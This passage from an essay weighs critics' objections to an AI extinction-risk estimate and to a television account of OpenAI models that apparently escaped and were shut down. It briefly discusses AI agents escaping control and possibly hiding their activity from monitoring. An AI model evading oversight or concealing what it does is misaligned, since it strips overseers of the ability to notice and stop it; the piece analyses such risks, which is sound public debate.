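The claim therefore has to be judged on its reasons, and the letter in Vrij Nederland is more useful for that than the talk of motives. Its signatories complain that 10% sounds specific, but that nobody can ever find the reasoning behind it. This is largely fair. Hubinger's estimate is a judgement, since he had no record of past extinctions by machines from which to calculate it. Axios explained that inside a laboratory such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The estimate also changed as others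 repeated it. Hubinger said more than 10%, the letter gives about 10%, and EenVandaag's *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* (2026) attributed the estimate to Coxon's colleagues in general. A reporter can avoid most of these problems by saying whose estimate it is and that it is a guess. People who put the chance near zero face the same uncertainty, and they seldom have a calculation either.

The letter's technical argument is that an AI agent, however advanced, depends on other software and a network connection, which people can inspect and shut off. In the case Klöpping described on television, OpenAI did shut the models down once it noticed. The signatories ask whether the models had really escaped or whether the company simply lacked good monitoring tools. It's a good question, but the second possibility is less comforting than they seem to think, because a company without good monitoring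 may not know when to shut an agent down. The incident shows that people could still stop the AI agents of 2026. It is little evidence that they could stop more capable ones, which might hide what they are doing.

Their argument that AI can't panic because panic requires a body is weaker. Klöpping's language may well have misled viewers, and a careful reporter would avoid it. But the argument for existential risk doesn't require a machine to feel anything, and Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, has no feelings.

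Other outsiders took some of the alarm seriously, but not the predictions of extinction. The Dutch AI expert Jarno Duursma told EenVandaag that the worries were justified, since people have less and less grip on systems that do creative and possibly dangerous things on the way to a goal. He called "exterminate" much too big a word and a bit of scaremongering. He was more concerned about hacking and biological weapons, and wanted an international agency for AI like the one for nuclear energy. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall found security experts making a similar case, that the known incidents call for tighter oversight rather than panic. That is a sensible reading of the incidents so far, but Hubinger was forecasting the next ten years, and past events can only partly confirm or refute his forecast.

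The critics have interests too. The signatories of the letter accuse Klöpping of building his brand by appearing on television, yet six of the eleven mention their own book under their names, and two of those books were due out the following month. That is no reason to disbelieve them. On the sceptical side, governments have the largest interests. According to Bits of Freedom, Presidents Trump and Xi both dismissed the AI executives' warnings as scaremongering. Their countries are competing to lead in AI and would lose something from a slowdown, so anyone who discounts Amodei's alarm because of his company's share price should also discount the presidents' reassurance.
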